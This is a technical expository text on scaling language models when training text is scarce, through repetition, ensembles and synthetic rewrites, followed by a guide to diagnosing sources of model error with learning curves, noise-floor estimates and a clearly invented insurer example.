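The best model size and number of passes also depend on the weight decay. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the fitted penalty coefficient by about 70%. Lovelace and colleagues then compared the two settings with 500 million tokens and $3\times10^{19}$ operations, using the best model size and number of passes for each. The stronger setting gave a perplexity of 16.63 instead of 18.16. But strong decay raised the loss of models trained for only one pass over the text, so it is worth using only when text is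 scarce.

In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) report that, on 100 million tokens, a recipe with fixed weight decay reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at $10^{19}$ operations and then got worse with more computation. They fitted formulas for how weight decay and learning rate should change with the model's size, the amount of text and the number of passes, and added a term for ensembles to the scaling law. Their loss was 3.27 at $10^{19}$ operations and below 3.20 at ten times that budget. Even with this tuning, the loss of single models eventually rose again. Under their law, almost all additional computation beyond a certain budget should go to more ensemble members, which improve the averaged prediction without any member having to overfit.

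### The NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs, an AI research company, runs an open contest to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens of web text. According to its *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an ensemble of ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each reached a loss that normally takes a standard language model 1 billion tokens, or ten times as much data.

A follow-up from the same company, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), raised the figure to about 12.9. *q0* saves many versions of a network during one long training run instead of training each ensemble member from scratch. The learning rate rises and falls in cycles, so the network settles on one solution, is saved, and then moves to a different one. Later versions also learn from the probabilities predicted by the version before them. With a total of 256 passes over the text, this method reached a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.048 for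 an ordinary ensemble, which it matched after about 56 passes. Continuing to 960 passes, nearly four times as much training, lowered the loss by another 0.016, to 2.987.

The tenfold and 5.17-fold figures are not directly comparable, because Kim and colleagues' baseline already used the best number of passes, whereas the Slowrun's baseline was trained on its text only once. Part of the tenfold gain therefore comes from repetition alone. Mandal and colleagues also used a small set of held-out text to choose their ensemble's weights, so their method uses slightly more than 100 million tokens. The company has an interest in these results, but Xu, Min and Kim's team at Stanford reached the same general conclusion with their own code and data.

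### Text written by models

Synthetic text, generated by a program or a language model, is a borderline case. It adds rows to the training set, but not necessarily any new observation of the world. Let $W$ stand for the facts one wants to learn, $D$ for the real text and $S$ for text from a model that has learned only from $D$. Then

$$I(W;S\mid D)=0,$$

because once $D$ is known, $S$ depends only on the model's random choices. A learner that had already extracted everything from $D$ would gain nothing from $S$. If $D$ left a question open, as in the hidden-bit problem, no amount of text generated from it would settle the question.

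Real networks do not extract everything from their training data, so restating the same content can help them. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested this with 5 billion tokens of educational web text. They trained a model on that text once, then had it rewrite the documents as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations. They then trained a second model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture beat the best result from repeating the originals, even after counting the computation used to generate the rewrites, though not the computation used to train the rewriter.

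This is nearly a pure test of synthetic text, but the rewriter learned its task from 1,000 examples (about 7 million tokens) written by a much stronger outside model, and the four formats reflect human judgements about useful ways to present information. Gains were smaller with a different collection of web text, and the original text alone worked better for question answering when the computing budget was small.

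When the rewriting model was trained on other sources, its text can contain new information. In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues used rewrites by SmolLM2, which had been trained on additional collections of code and mathematics. Training a 22-billion-parameter model on data that was 32% rewrites cut its average loss across 16 text sources from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte. A third of this improvement came from one source of programming code, so the rewrites were partly passing on data from SmolLM2's training.

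*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) measures how many fresh tokens a repeated or paraphrased token is worth. That value fell as more repeated or paraphrased tokens were added, and the total gain levelled off. Paraphrasing worked better than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition worked better above about 190 million. Qin and colleagues expect paraphrasing to be ineffective for models with 7 billion or more parameters, but they extrapolated this from models of up to 600 million. The 22-billion-parameter result does not refute their prediction, because that experiment combined rewriting with outside knowledge and had plenty of real text.

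Text with no connection to language has helped even less. Some researchers first train models on nested brackets or patterns from simulated grids, hoping to teach general skills such as tracking distant connections. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found that, for the same total computation, repeating 100 million tokens of real text gave a lower loss than any of these exercises they tried. Adding the exercises to the usual training helped when models had 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, but not when they had 1 billion. A previously reported 5.4% cut in perplexity disappeared when they changed the random starting weights of both the models trained on the exercises and the comparison models.

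### What new text still adds, and the price of doing without it

New text remains useful with all of these methods. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the estimated limit fell with every increase. Their fitted curves imply that doubling the 200 million tokens would lower the limit of their best recipe from 3.17 to about 2.98. Min also found lower losses as the unique text grew from 333 million to 3 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues found that having too little text harmed larger models more, so a developer who enlarges a model has more to gain from finding new documents.

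It is uncertain how far the savings extend to commercial models. Kim and colleagues' curves for the standard and improved recipes have similar shapes, which suggests that the fivefold saving would persist with larger collections of text. Qin and colleagues' law, however, predicts that repetition brings a smaller proportional benefit as the collection grows. For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion unique tokens, unlimited repetition would be worth at most about four times as much fresh text as the model already had. With ten times as many unique tokens, that multiple would fall by about 60%. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. But the studies of repeated text used at most 30 billion unique tokens, about one-fiftieth of Chinchilla's supply in 2022, so any claim about larger collections is an extrapolation.

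Substituting computation for data also takes much more computation as the supply of text grows. Even the Slowrun's limited category, which allows one hour on eight high-end processors, uses 100 times the computation of the baseline, according to Q Labs. By Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb, the amount of computation at which a second ensemble member becomes worth training grows with the 1.9th power of the number of unique tokens, so ten times as much text raises that threshold about 80-fold.

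Getting better predictions from the same data can take a long time, and adding processors does not always shorten it. Small batches help a model learn from repeated text, but they require more updates, which must run one after another. Min extrapolated the best recipe to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens, which would need about 214 passes over the data and 340 million updates. At 2.1 seconds per update on about 6,100 processors, training would take 22.6 years. Min calls the figure illustrative because the extrapolation goes far beyond any model in the experiments. A developer with a deadline would have to use larger batches or fewer passes and accept a higher loss.

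## How to tell what limits a model's error

Anyone who can retrain a model and pay for some extra labels can usually find out what is holding it back. Six tests, in rough order of cost, do most of the work:

1. Compare the error on the training examples with the error on held-out ones.
2. Train on subsets of increasing size and fit a curve to the errors.
3. Vary the model's size, regularisation and training length with the data fixed.
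4. Estimate the noise floor from repeated labels.
5. Add or remove input variables.
6. Break the error down by source and region, and buy a small sample from where the model fails.

Noise, missing variables and examples from the wrong source can all cause error, but people often ask only whether a model is *data-limited*, meaning that estimation error dominates, or *model-limited*, meaning that approximation or optimisation error does. Someone choosing between only these two labels may collect more data without reducing the error, or enlarge a model that is already good enough.

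The tests below use the invented example of an insurer that wants to sort household claims into urgent and not urgent. It has 160,000 past claims, each labelled by a claims handler who read the whole file. The model uses only the boxes on the claim form, not the customer's description of the damage. A tenth of new claims arrive through a phone app, but hardly any of the past ones did.

### Training error and validation error

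The insurer's model misclassifies 9% of its training claims, 10% of held-out claims from the same years and 11% of recent claims. Since the model does almost as well on held-out claims as on training claims, estimation error is probably small. The extra percentage point of error on recent claims may indicate a problem with the source of the training data. The 9% error on training claims could mean that the model is too simple, that training stopped too early, or that the claim form does not contain enough information to determine the label.

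The gap between training and validation error overstates the estimation error, because fitting the quirks of a sample also pushes the training error below the noise floor. For least squares with $p$ questions, $n$ pupils and a noise floor of $s^2$, the expected training error is $s^2(n-p-1)/n$. With the school authority's 240 questions, 2,000 pupils and noise floor of 170, the training error is 149.5 and the error on new pupils is 193.2. The gap is 43.7, but the estimation error is 193.2 minus 170, or 23.2.

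The test is least informative for networks that can memorise their training set. Their training error is zero, so the gap between training and validation error equals the whole validation error, including the part due to noise. Copies of training examples in the validation set can also make the validation error too low. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) note in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* that the test images of CIFAR-10 include exact and near copies of training images. A leading network's error rose slightly on a version of the test set without the copies, and much more on a newly collected test set.

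### Fitting a learning curve

To measure a learning curve:

1. Set aside validation cases from where the model will be used, and keep them fixed.
2. Draw nested subsets of the training data, so that each contains all the smaller ones.
3. Train on each subset with several random seeds, tune the settings afresh at each size, and average the errors.
4. Fit the formula $\text{error} = a + b\,n^{-c}$.

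Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, trained models on nested subsets of eight large tables, doubling from 10,000 rows to about 10 million, with ten seeds per model. More rows kept helping on most tasks, but performance on a financial forecasting task largely levelled off at around a million. Better learning methods still lowered the error as the tables grew, so even where more data reduces error, a better method can reduce it further.

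The insurer's errors are 0.14, 0.12 and 0.11 at 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000 claims. Each size is four times the last, so one can fit the curve by hand. The error fell by 0.02 and then by 0.01, so each quadrupling reduces it by half as much as the one before, which gives $4^{-c}=0.5$ and $c=0.5$. The next reductions would be 0.005, 0.0025 and so on, adding up to 0.01, so the limit $a$ is 0.10 and $b$ is 4. Quadrupling the data again would take 480,000 new claims and reduce the error by 0.005.

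Rearranging the formula gives the number of examples needed for a target error $t$:

$$n=\left(\frac{b}{t-a}\right)^{1/c}.$$

An error of 0.109 takes about 197,500 claims, 0.105 takes 640,000 and 0.101 takes 16 million. No number of claims gets below 0.10.

Small measurement errors can change these estimates considerably. If the last error had been 0.111 instead of 0.110, the fitted limit would be 0.104 and the next quadrupling would reduce the error by 0.004. With 0.109, the limit would be 0.096 and the reduction 0.006. Measuring an error rate of 0.11 with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 98,000 validation claims, although using the same claims at every training size cancels some of the noise in the comparison. A formula with three constants also fits three points exactly, even if the formula is wrong. Using seven or eight training sizes is much safer, especially since some learners'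 error curves rise in places.

### Why the fitted limit is not the noise floor

The constant $a$ is the error that this model, trained this way on these variables, would approach with unlimited rows from this source. It includes the noise floor, the approximation error, any optimisation error that persists at every dataset size, and the error from learning from the wrong cases. The straight line fitted to a quadratic curve had a limit of 0.099, although the noise was only 0.01.

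A large study of such fits on tabular data shows how much the limit depends on the kind of model. For *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026), 127 members of a graduate course each ran the same protocol on three of 18 datasets, producing 1,648 fitted curves for six kinds of model. The fit was good, with an $R^2$ above 0.8, for 77.7% of the curves. Ding calls the fitted constant "irreducible error", but its median was 0.11 for random forests, 0.14 for linear models and 0.21 for gradient boosting, though these medians cover somewhat different mixes of datasets. The most extreme case was the lasso, a regression that penalises large weights. Its median limit was 0.999, on a scale where 1 means doing no better than predicting the average. Noise in the outcomes cannot explain this result; Ding traces it to a fixed penalty that shrank every weight to zero when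 data were scarce.

Gradient boosting also had the lowest error on half the datasets when trained on all the data, despite its higher median limit. Random forests improved more slowly, with a median exponent of 0.33, compared with 0.48 for gradient boosting. Over a limited range of training set sizes, error that falls slowly toward a low limit is hard to distinguish from error that falls quickly toward a high one, so choosing between models by their fitted limits alone is risky.

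### How well learning curves predict data needs

Predicting a model's error at a given dataset size is easier than predicting how much data it needs to reach a given error. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that needed 900,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, to reach 67% accuracy. Four formulas, each fitted to results from up to 600,000 images, predicted the accuracy at 900,000 to within 1 to 6 percentage points, but their estimates of the number of images required were off by 120,000 to 310,000. Accuracy barely rises with more images at that size, so a small error in the predicted accuracy produces a large error in the estimated number of images.

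Forecasts from small samples were much worse. When fitted to a tenth of ImageNet, the power law's predictions of accuracy were typically off by 24 points, compared with 5 points when fitted to half. An arctangent curve was off by only 3 and 0.7 points, although theory favours power laws. Each formula tended to err in one direction, so fitting several gives a rough range. Mahmood and colleagues recommend collecting data in up to five rounds, refitting after each, and adding a correction learned from earlier projects. The rounds help because each one replaces part of the extrapolation with a measurement.

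The conclusion can depend on which formula is fitted to the results. Kruzel and Klein (2026), in *Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, found that accuracy on six sets of motion-sensor recordings grew with the logarithm of the sample size, and that power laws fitted worse. They propose using such curves to plan full recording campaigns from small pilots. But a logarithm grows without limit and accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the formula must eventually fail and can't predict where accuracy will level off.

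Fitted exponents also vary between people who follow the same instructions. In Ding's study, they typically differed by about 14% for the same model and dataset, even with the same random seed, because participants cleaned and encoded the data differently. With the same limit, halving the remaining 0.01 would take about 800,000 claims instead of 640,000 if the insurer's exponent were 14% lower, and about 540,000 if it were 14% higher.

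Extrapolating from small samples has also had mixed results in medical studies. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) says that extrapolation from pilot data varies in accuracy, and cites better results when researchers added similar data from elsewhere. In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) fitted power laws to chest X-ray classifiers trained on at most 50 positive cases, then predicted how many cases each would need to reach an AUC of 0.90. Forecasts of the final score improved quickly until the fit included about 50 to 100 cases. Some of the predicted requirements were infinite, and one fit predicted that 67 cases would be enough for collapsed lung tissue, although the model's AUC was 0.81 with all the available training cases.

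Some forecasts for language models have been better. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports an average error below 3 percentage points when predicting benchmark accuracy for compute budgets up to 6.7 times larger than any used in the fit. Larger compute budgets allow for larger models as well as more text, so these forecasts do not show how much accuracy would improve with more text alone.

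Yan and colleagues cite evidence that extrapolating a fitted curve to choose between learners often works no better than picking the one that performs best on the largest training set tried so far.

### Changing the model with the data fixed

If a larger model lowers the validation error, the smaller one had approximation error. If longer training lowers both training and validation error, the problem was optimisation. If a smaller model or a stronger regularisation penalty lowers the validation error, estimation error was the larger problem, and more rows would probably help too. If none of these changes has much effect, the remaining possible causes are noise, missing variables and the source of the data.

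Each model size needs its own tuning. Anyone who tested the language models trained on 200 million tokens with only the usual weight decay would have wrongly concluded that making them larger did not help. A plateau across one family of models is also weak evidence of a noise floor, because the models can share a limitation.

The result can also depend on the validation set. Rubachev and colleagues trained networks of 11 widths, from about 10,000 to 10 million parameters, with 100 combinations of learning rate and weight decay at each width. On held-out rows that resembled the training data, larger networks did better, and their advantage grew with the size of the training set. On shifted data, mostly from later periods, going beyond a moderate size brought little or no consistent benefit. A developer who validated only on the first kind of data would have chosen a larger network than the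 model's users needed.

### Estimating the noise floor from labels

Suppose there are two classes, and let $c_i$ be the probability that case $i$ belongs to class 1. The best possible predictor picks the likelier class and is wrong with probability $\min(c_i, 1-c_i)$. Ishida and colleagues therefore estimate the floor by averaging this quantity over $n$ cases:

$$\hat\beta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(c_i,\,1-c_i).$$

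If three claims have probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10 of being true, the more likely answer for each has a 0.05, 0.40 and 0.10 chance of being wrong. The average of these chances, 0.18, is an estimate of the floor, the lowest achievable error rate. The calculation doesn't require a model or the cases, so a hospital could do it from its doctors' stated confidence without releasing any records. With 10,000 known probabilities, the estimate is within 0.7 percentage points of the true floor at least 95% of the time.

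Nobody knows the $c_i$ exactly, so researchers usually substitute a *soft label*, the share of several people who put the case in class 1. Ishida and colleagues collected such labels for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing photographs, which they divided into two groups. They estimated the floor at 3.48%. An ordinary network misclassified 3.85% of images, judged against labels drawn from the same people, so a better model could reduce the error by at most about 0.4 percentage points.

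Too few labels per case make the estimated error floor too low. With one label each, every case contributes zero. A case with a true probability of 0.6 should contribute 0.40, but it contributes an average of 0.24 with three labels and about 0.395 with 50. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, proved that this bias is always downward if the labels come from the true probabilities. They also showed that it shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/m$ for clear-cut cases with $m$ labels each, and to $1/\sqrt m$ for cases near an even split.

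For CIFAR-10 images split into animals and other things, with about 50 labels per image, the 2022 theory allowed a bias of up to 0.557, which is higher than the floor can be in any two-class problem. The 2025 bound is much smaller, at 0.00276, but it is still more than five times the leading network's error rate of 0.0005, so the bound alone is not enough to tell whether the network has reached the floor.

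Labels made under harder conditions raise the estimate of the error floor. The people who supplied the repeated labels for CIFAR-10 saw only images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the original labels came partly from searches for the full-size pictures. The later labellers were less sure, and the network's error came out below the estimated floor, which should be impossible. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against the later labels instead, its error was level with the floor or slightly above it. The floor and the model's error must therefore be based on the same labels.

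Ushio and colleagues offer a correction for distorted soft labels. It needs one ordinary label per case from the right source, and soft labels that at least put the cases in the right order:

1. Sort the cases by soft label.
2. Replace the soft labels with the sequence of probabilities that never decreases and has the smallest squared distance from the ordinary labels.
3. Put the new probabilities into the formula for the floor.

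If four sorted cases have the labels 0, 1, 0 and 1, the closest non-decreasing sequence is 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the estimated floor is 0.25. Four cases are far too few in practice. The method is called isotonic calibration, and its error shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/3}$, apart from a smaller random term.

Even perfectly calibrated probabilities can give the wrong error floor. If half the cases belong to each class and anyone can tell the classes apart, answering 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives a floor of 0.5 instead of zero. For the same reason, a model's own probabilities are a poor substitute for people's labels. In most of Ishida and colleagues' simulations, using an overconfident network's outputs gave too low a floor.

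The true error floor of a real dataset is unknown, but researchers can check an estimator by adding a known amount of label noise. If coin tosses replace a random fifth of the labels, a floor of 0.04 should rise to $0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.04=0.132$. A good estimator tracks such changes. Ushio and colleagues ran tests of this kind and found that isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, a simpler method, were among the best on most datasets, while beta calibration often did much worse. An estimator can pass and still be wrong, because the test checks only that each estimate lies in a possible range.

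The meaning of an error floor depends on what the labels record. For ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Ishida and colleagues estimated floors of 6.8% to 9.6% for the years 2017 to 2023, using reviewers' scores as soft labels and acceptance decisions as ordinary ones. Because these labels record decisions rather than the quality of the papers, the floors measure how unpredictable the decisions are given the scores. Ushio and colleagues instead describe such a figure as the chance that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one, but the floor could be low and the decisions still poor if all the reviewers shared a prejudice.

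The method also has two practical limits. Its published theory covers only two classes, and many outcomes happen only once. A pupil receives one final grade, for example, and asking several people to guess it would measure their opinions. For such outcomes, researchers need an outside model of chance, like the simulated ceiling for births, or have to accept that the lowest error achieved so far is only an upper bound on the lowest possible error.

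The insurer can have several handlers read the same files. Suppose this puts the error floor at 0.04. That floor applies to the whole file, including the customer's description. It may be higher for the form alone, which is all the model sees. The model's fitted limit is 0.10, so the remaining 0.06 could come from the model, the variables or the source.

### Adding and removing variables

A researcher can test a new variable by collecting it for a sample of existing cases and training the model on that sample with and without it. If the error is lower with the variable, part of what looked like noise was due to its absence. A better measurement of the outcome is also worth testing this way, since Yan and Rahal count it as a separate source of improvement.

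A variable that fails a trial may still be useful. With few cases, the extra learning error from adding it can hide its value, as happened with the school authority's 200 additional questions. Comparing learning curves is safer than comparing errors at a single training-set size.

Removing a variable and retraining takes less work, but the results need careful interpretation. If two columns carry nearly the same information, removing either one changes little, although removing both would make the model much worse. Variables that matter only in combination, such as the positions of two switches that control the same staircase lamp, need testing together. A very large gain from one column is a reason to check when it was recorded. For example, if handlers fill in a box after deciding that a claim is urgent, the box will still be empty when the model has to make its prediction.

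### Looking for the places where the model fails

Sorting the existing validation errors by source, region and date takes almost no work, so there is no reason to leave it until last. The insurer already knew that its model misclassifies 11% of claims overall. By sorting the errors, it finds that the rate is 20% for app claims and 10% for the rest.

A model may have high error in one group because it has seen too few such cases, because the group lacks a useful variable, or because the group's outcomes are noisier. Labeling the same cases more than once can test for noise, and training on a pilot sample from the group can test whether the model had seen too few cases. For example, an insurer with high error on app claims could label 4,000 of them, add 3,000 to the training data and test on the other 1,000. It could then train a second version with 3,000 extra ordinary claims instead and test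 it on the same 1,000 app claims. If only the extra app claims reduce the error, the original training data had too few of them.

A small group can appear to have a high error rate by chance. An error rate of 20% measured on 50 claims has a standard error of nearly 6 points, and someone who tests 20 groups at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm. The pilot should therefore supply fresh test cases as well as training cases.

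A pilot too small to train on can still help to choose between models. When Rubachev and colleagues tuned neural networks on validation data that resembled the training rows, the error on shifted test data in several tasks began to rise with more training data at around a million rows. When they tuned on validation data closer to the test conditions, that error generally held steady or fell. They also tried *tabular foundation models*, which take the training rows as input instead of adjusting their weights. Adding the better-matched cases to that input improved predictions, but they still got worse as the number of other rows grew.

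### Dividing the insurer's error

The insurer now measures learning curves for two changes. These figures are invented too:

| | 10,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 | Fitted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present model, form only | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Larger model, form only | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Larger model, form and description | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.085 | 0.06 |

The larger model lowers the limit by 0.02, and adding the customers' descriptions lowers it by another 0.02. With both changes and all 160,000 claims, the error is 0.175 on app claims and 0.075 on the rest. Repeated labels show that app claims are no noisier than others. After training on the pilot, the model does equally well on both groups, so the overall error falls by 0.01, to 0.075. If this gain also applies to the limit, the limit is 0.05. By these tests, 0.02 of the original 0.06 came from the model, 0.02 from the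 variables and 0.01 from the source. The remaining 0.01 could be due to a further weakness of the model, or to a floor estimate that is too low because too few handlers read each file.

These shares depend on the order of the tests. Suppose adding the descriptions to the present model lowers its limit only from 0.10 to 0.09, because a simple model can do little with text. If the insurer had added them first, it would have credited 0.01 to the variables and 0.03 to the model. The total is the same in either order, but no division of it is uniquely correct.

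Changing the model also changes how much additional data reduces error. The larger model does better than the present one at 160,000 claims but worse at 10,000, so an insurer with a small sample would have rejected it. With the descriptions included, quadrupling the claims would reduce error by 0.0125 instead of 0.005.

### The cost of the next gain

To choose between data and modelling, compare what each next step costs for the same fall in error. Suppose labelling a claim costs 50p. Lowering the present model's error from 0.110 to 0.109 takes 37,500 more claims, from the formula for $n$. The other prices are equally invented:

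| Step | Cost | Fall in error | Cost per 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37,500 ordinary claims, present model | £18,800 | 0.001 | £18,800 |
| Larger model | £15,000 | 0.010 | £1,500 |
| Descriptions, after the larger model | £45,000 | 0.015 | £3,000 |
| 4,000 app claims, after both | £2,000 | 0.010 | £200 |
| 13,600 ordinary claims, after the larger model and descriptions | £6,800 | 0.001 | £6,800 |

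The app claims are also more data, but they reduce error at by far the lowest cost. Ordinary claims are the most expensive way to reduce error at the start, but that cost falls by almost two-thirds once the model can make better use of them. The comparison is therefore worth repeating after each step. It should also include running costs, which may be higher for a larger model.

Nechaev and colleagues' X-ray study shows how large such differences can be. To detect a lung mass with an AUC of 0.90, a classifier built on a general-purpose image network would have needed more than a million positive cases, according to the fitted curve. One built on a network already trained on a million medical images with text would have needed 53. The first estimate is a long extrapolation and should not be taken literally, but with all the available cases the two classifiers reached AUCs of 0.71 and 0.96.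 The better network also required a great deal of data, but its developers had already trained it, so the hospital needed only labels for its own task.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

Ensemble disagreement is not among the six tests because the members of an ensemble can agree on a question that is still unresolved. A flat learning curve does not prove that the data are uninformative, and Young's test cannot prove it either, since it can show only that data are informative. When a model has several of the symptoms below, it makes sense to try the easiest remedy first and then measure again.

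| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation error is well above training error, and the learning curve is still falling | Estimation error | More rows, a stronger penalty or an average of several models | The error at the next size matches the fitted curve |
| Training and validation error are both high, and a larger model lowers them | Approximation error | A richer class of models | The fitted limit falls |
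| Longer training or new settings lower both errors | Optimisation error | Better tuning | Several seeds reach the same error |
| The error is close to the floor from repeated labels | Noise | Stop, or look for new variables | The labellers saw what the model sees, and the same labels score both |
| The curve is flat above the floor, and larger models do not help | Missing variables | New or better-measured columns | Learning curves with and without them, on the same cases |
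| The error is much higher in one region, period or group | Wrong source | Cases from that group | Fresh test cases from the group, with repeated labels to rule out noise |
| The training data contain no cases of the kind in question | Target not identifiable | A different kind of data, such as a randomised trial | A few relevant cases change the predictions |
| The error rises as rows are added | Peaking, dipping or a shift in the source | A tuned penalty, a richer model, a better-matched training objective or better-matched validation data | More closely spaced sizes and more seeds |
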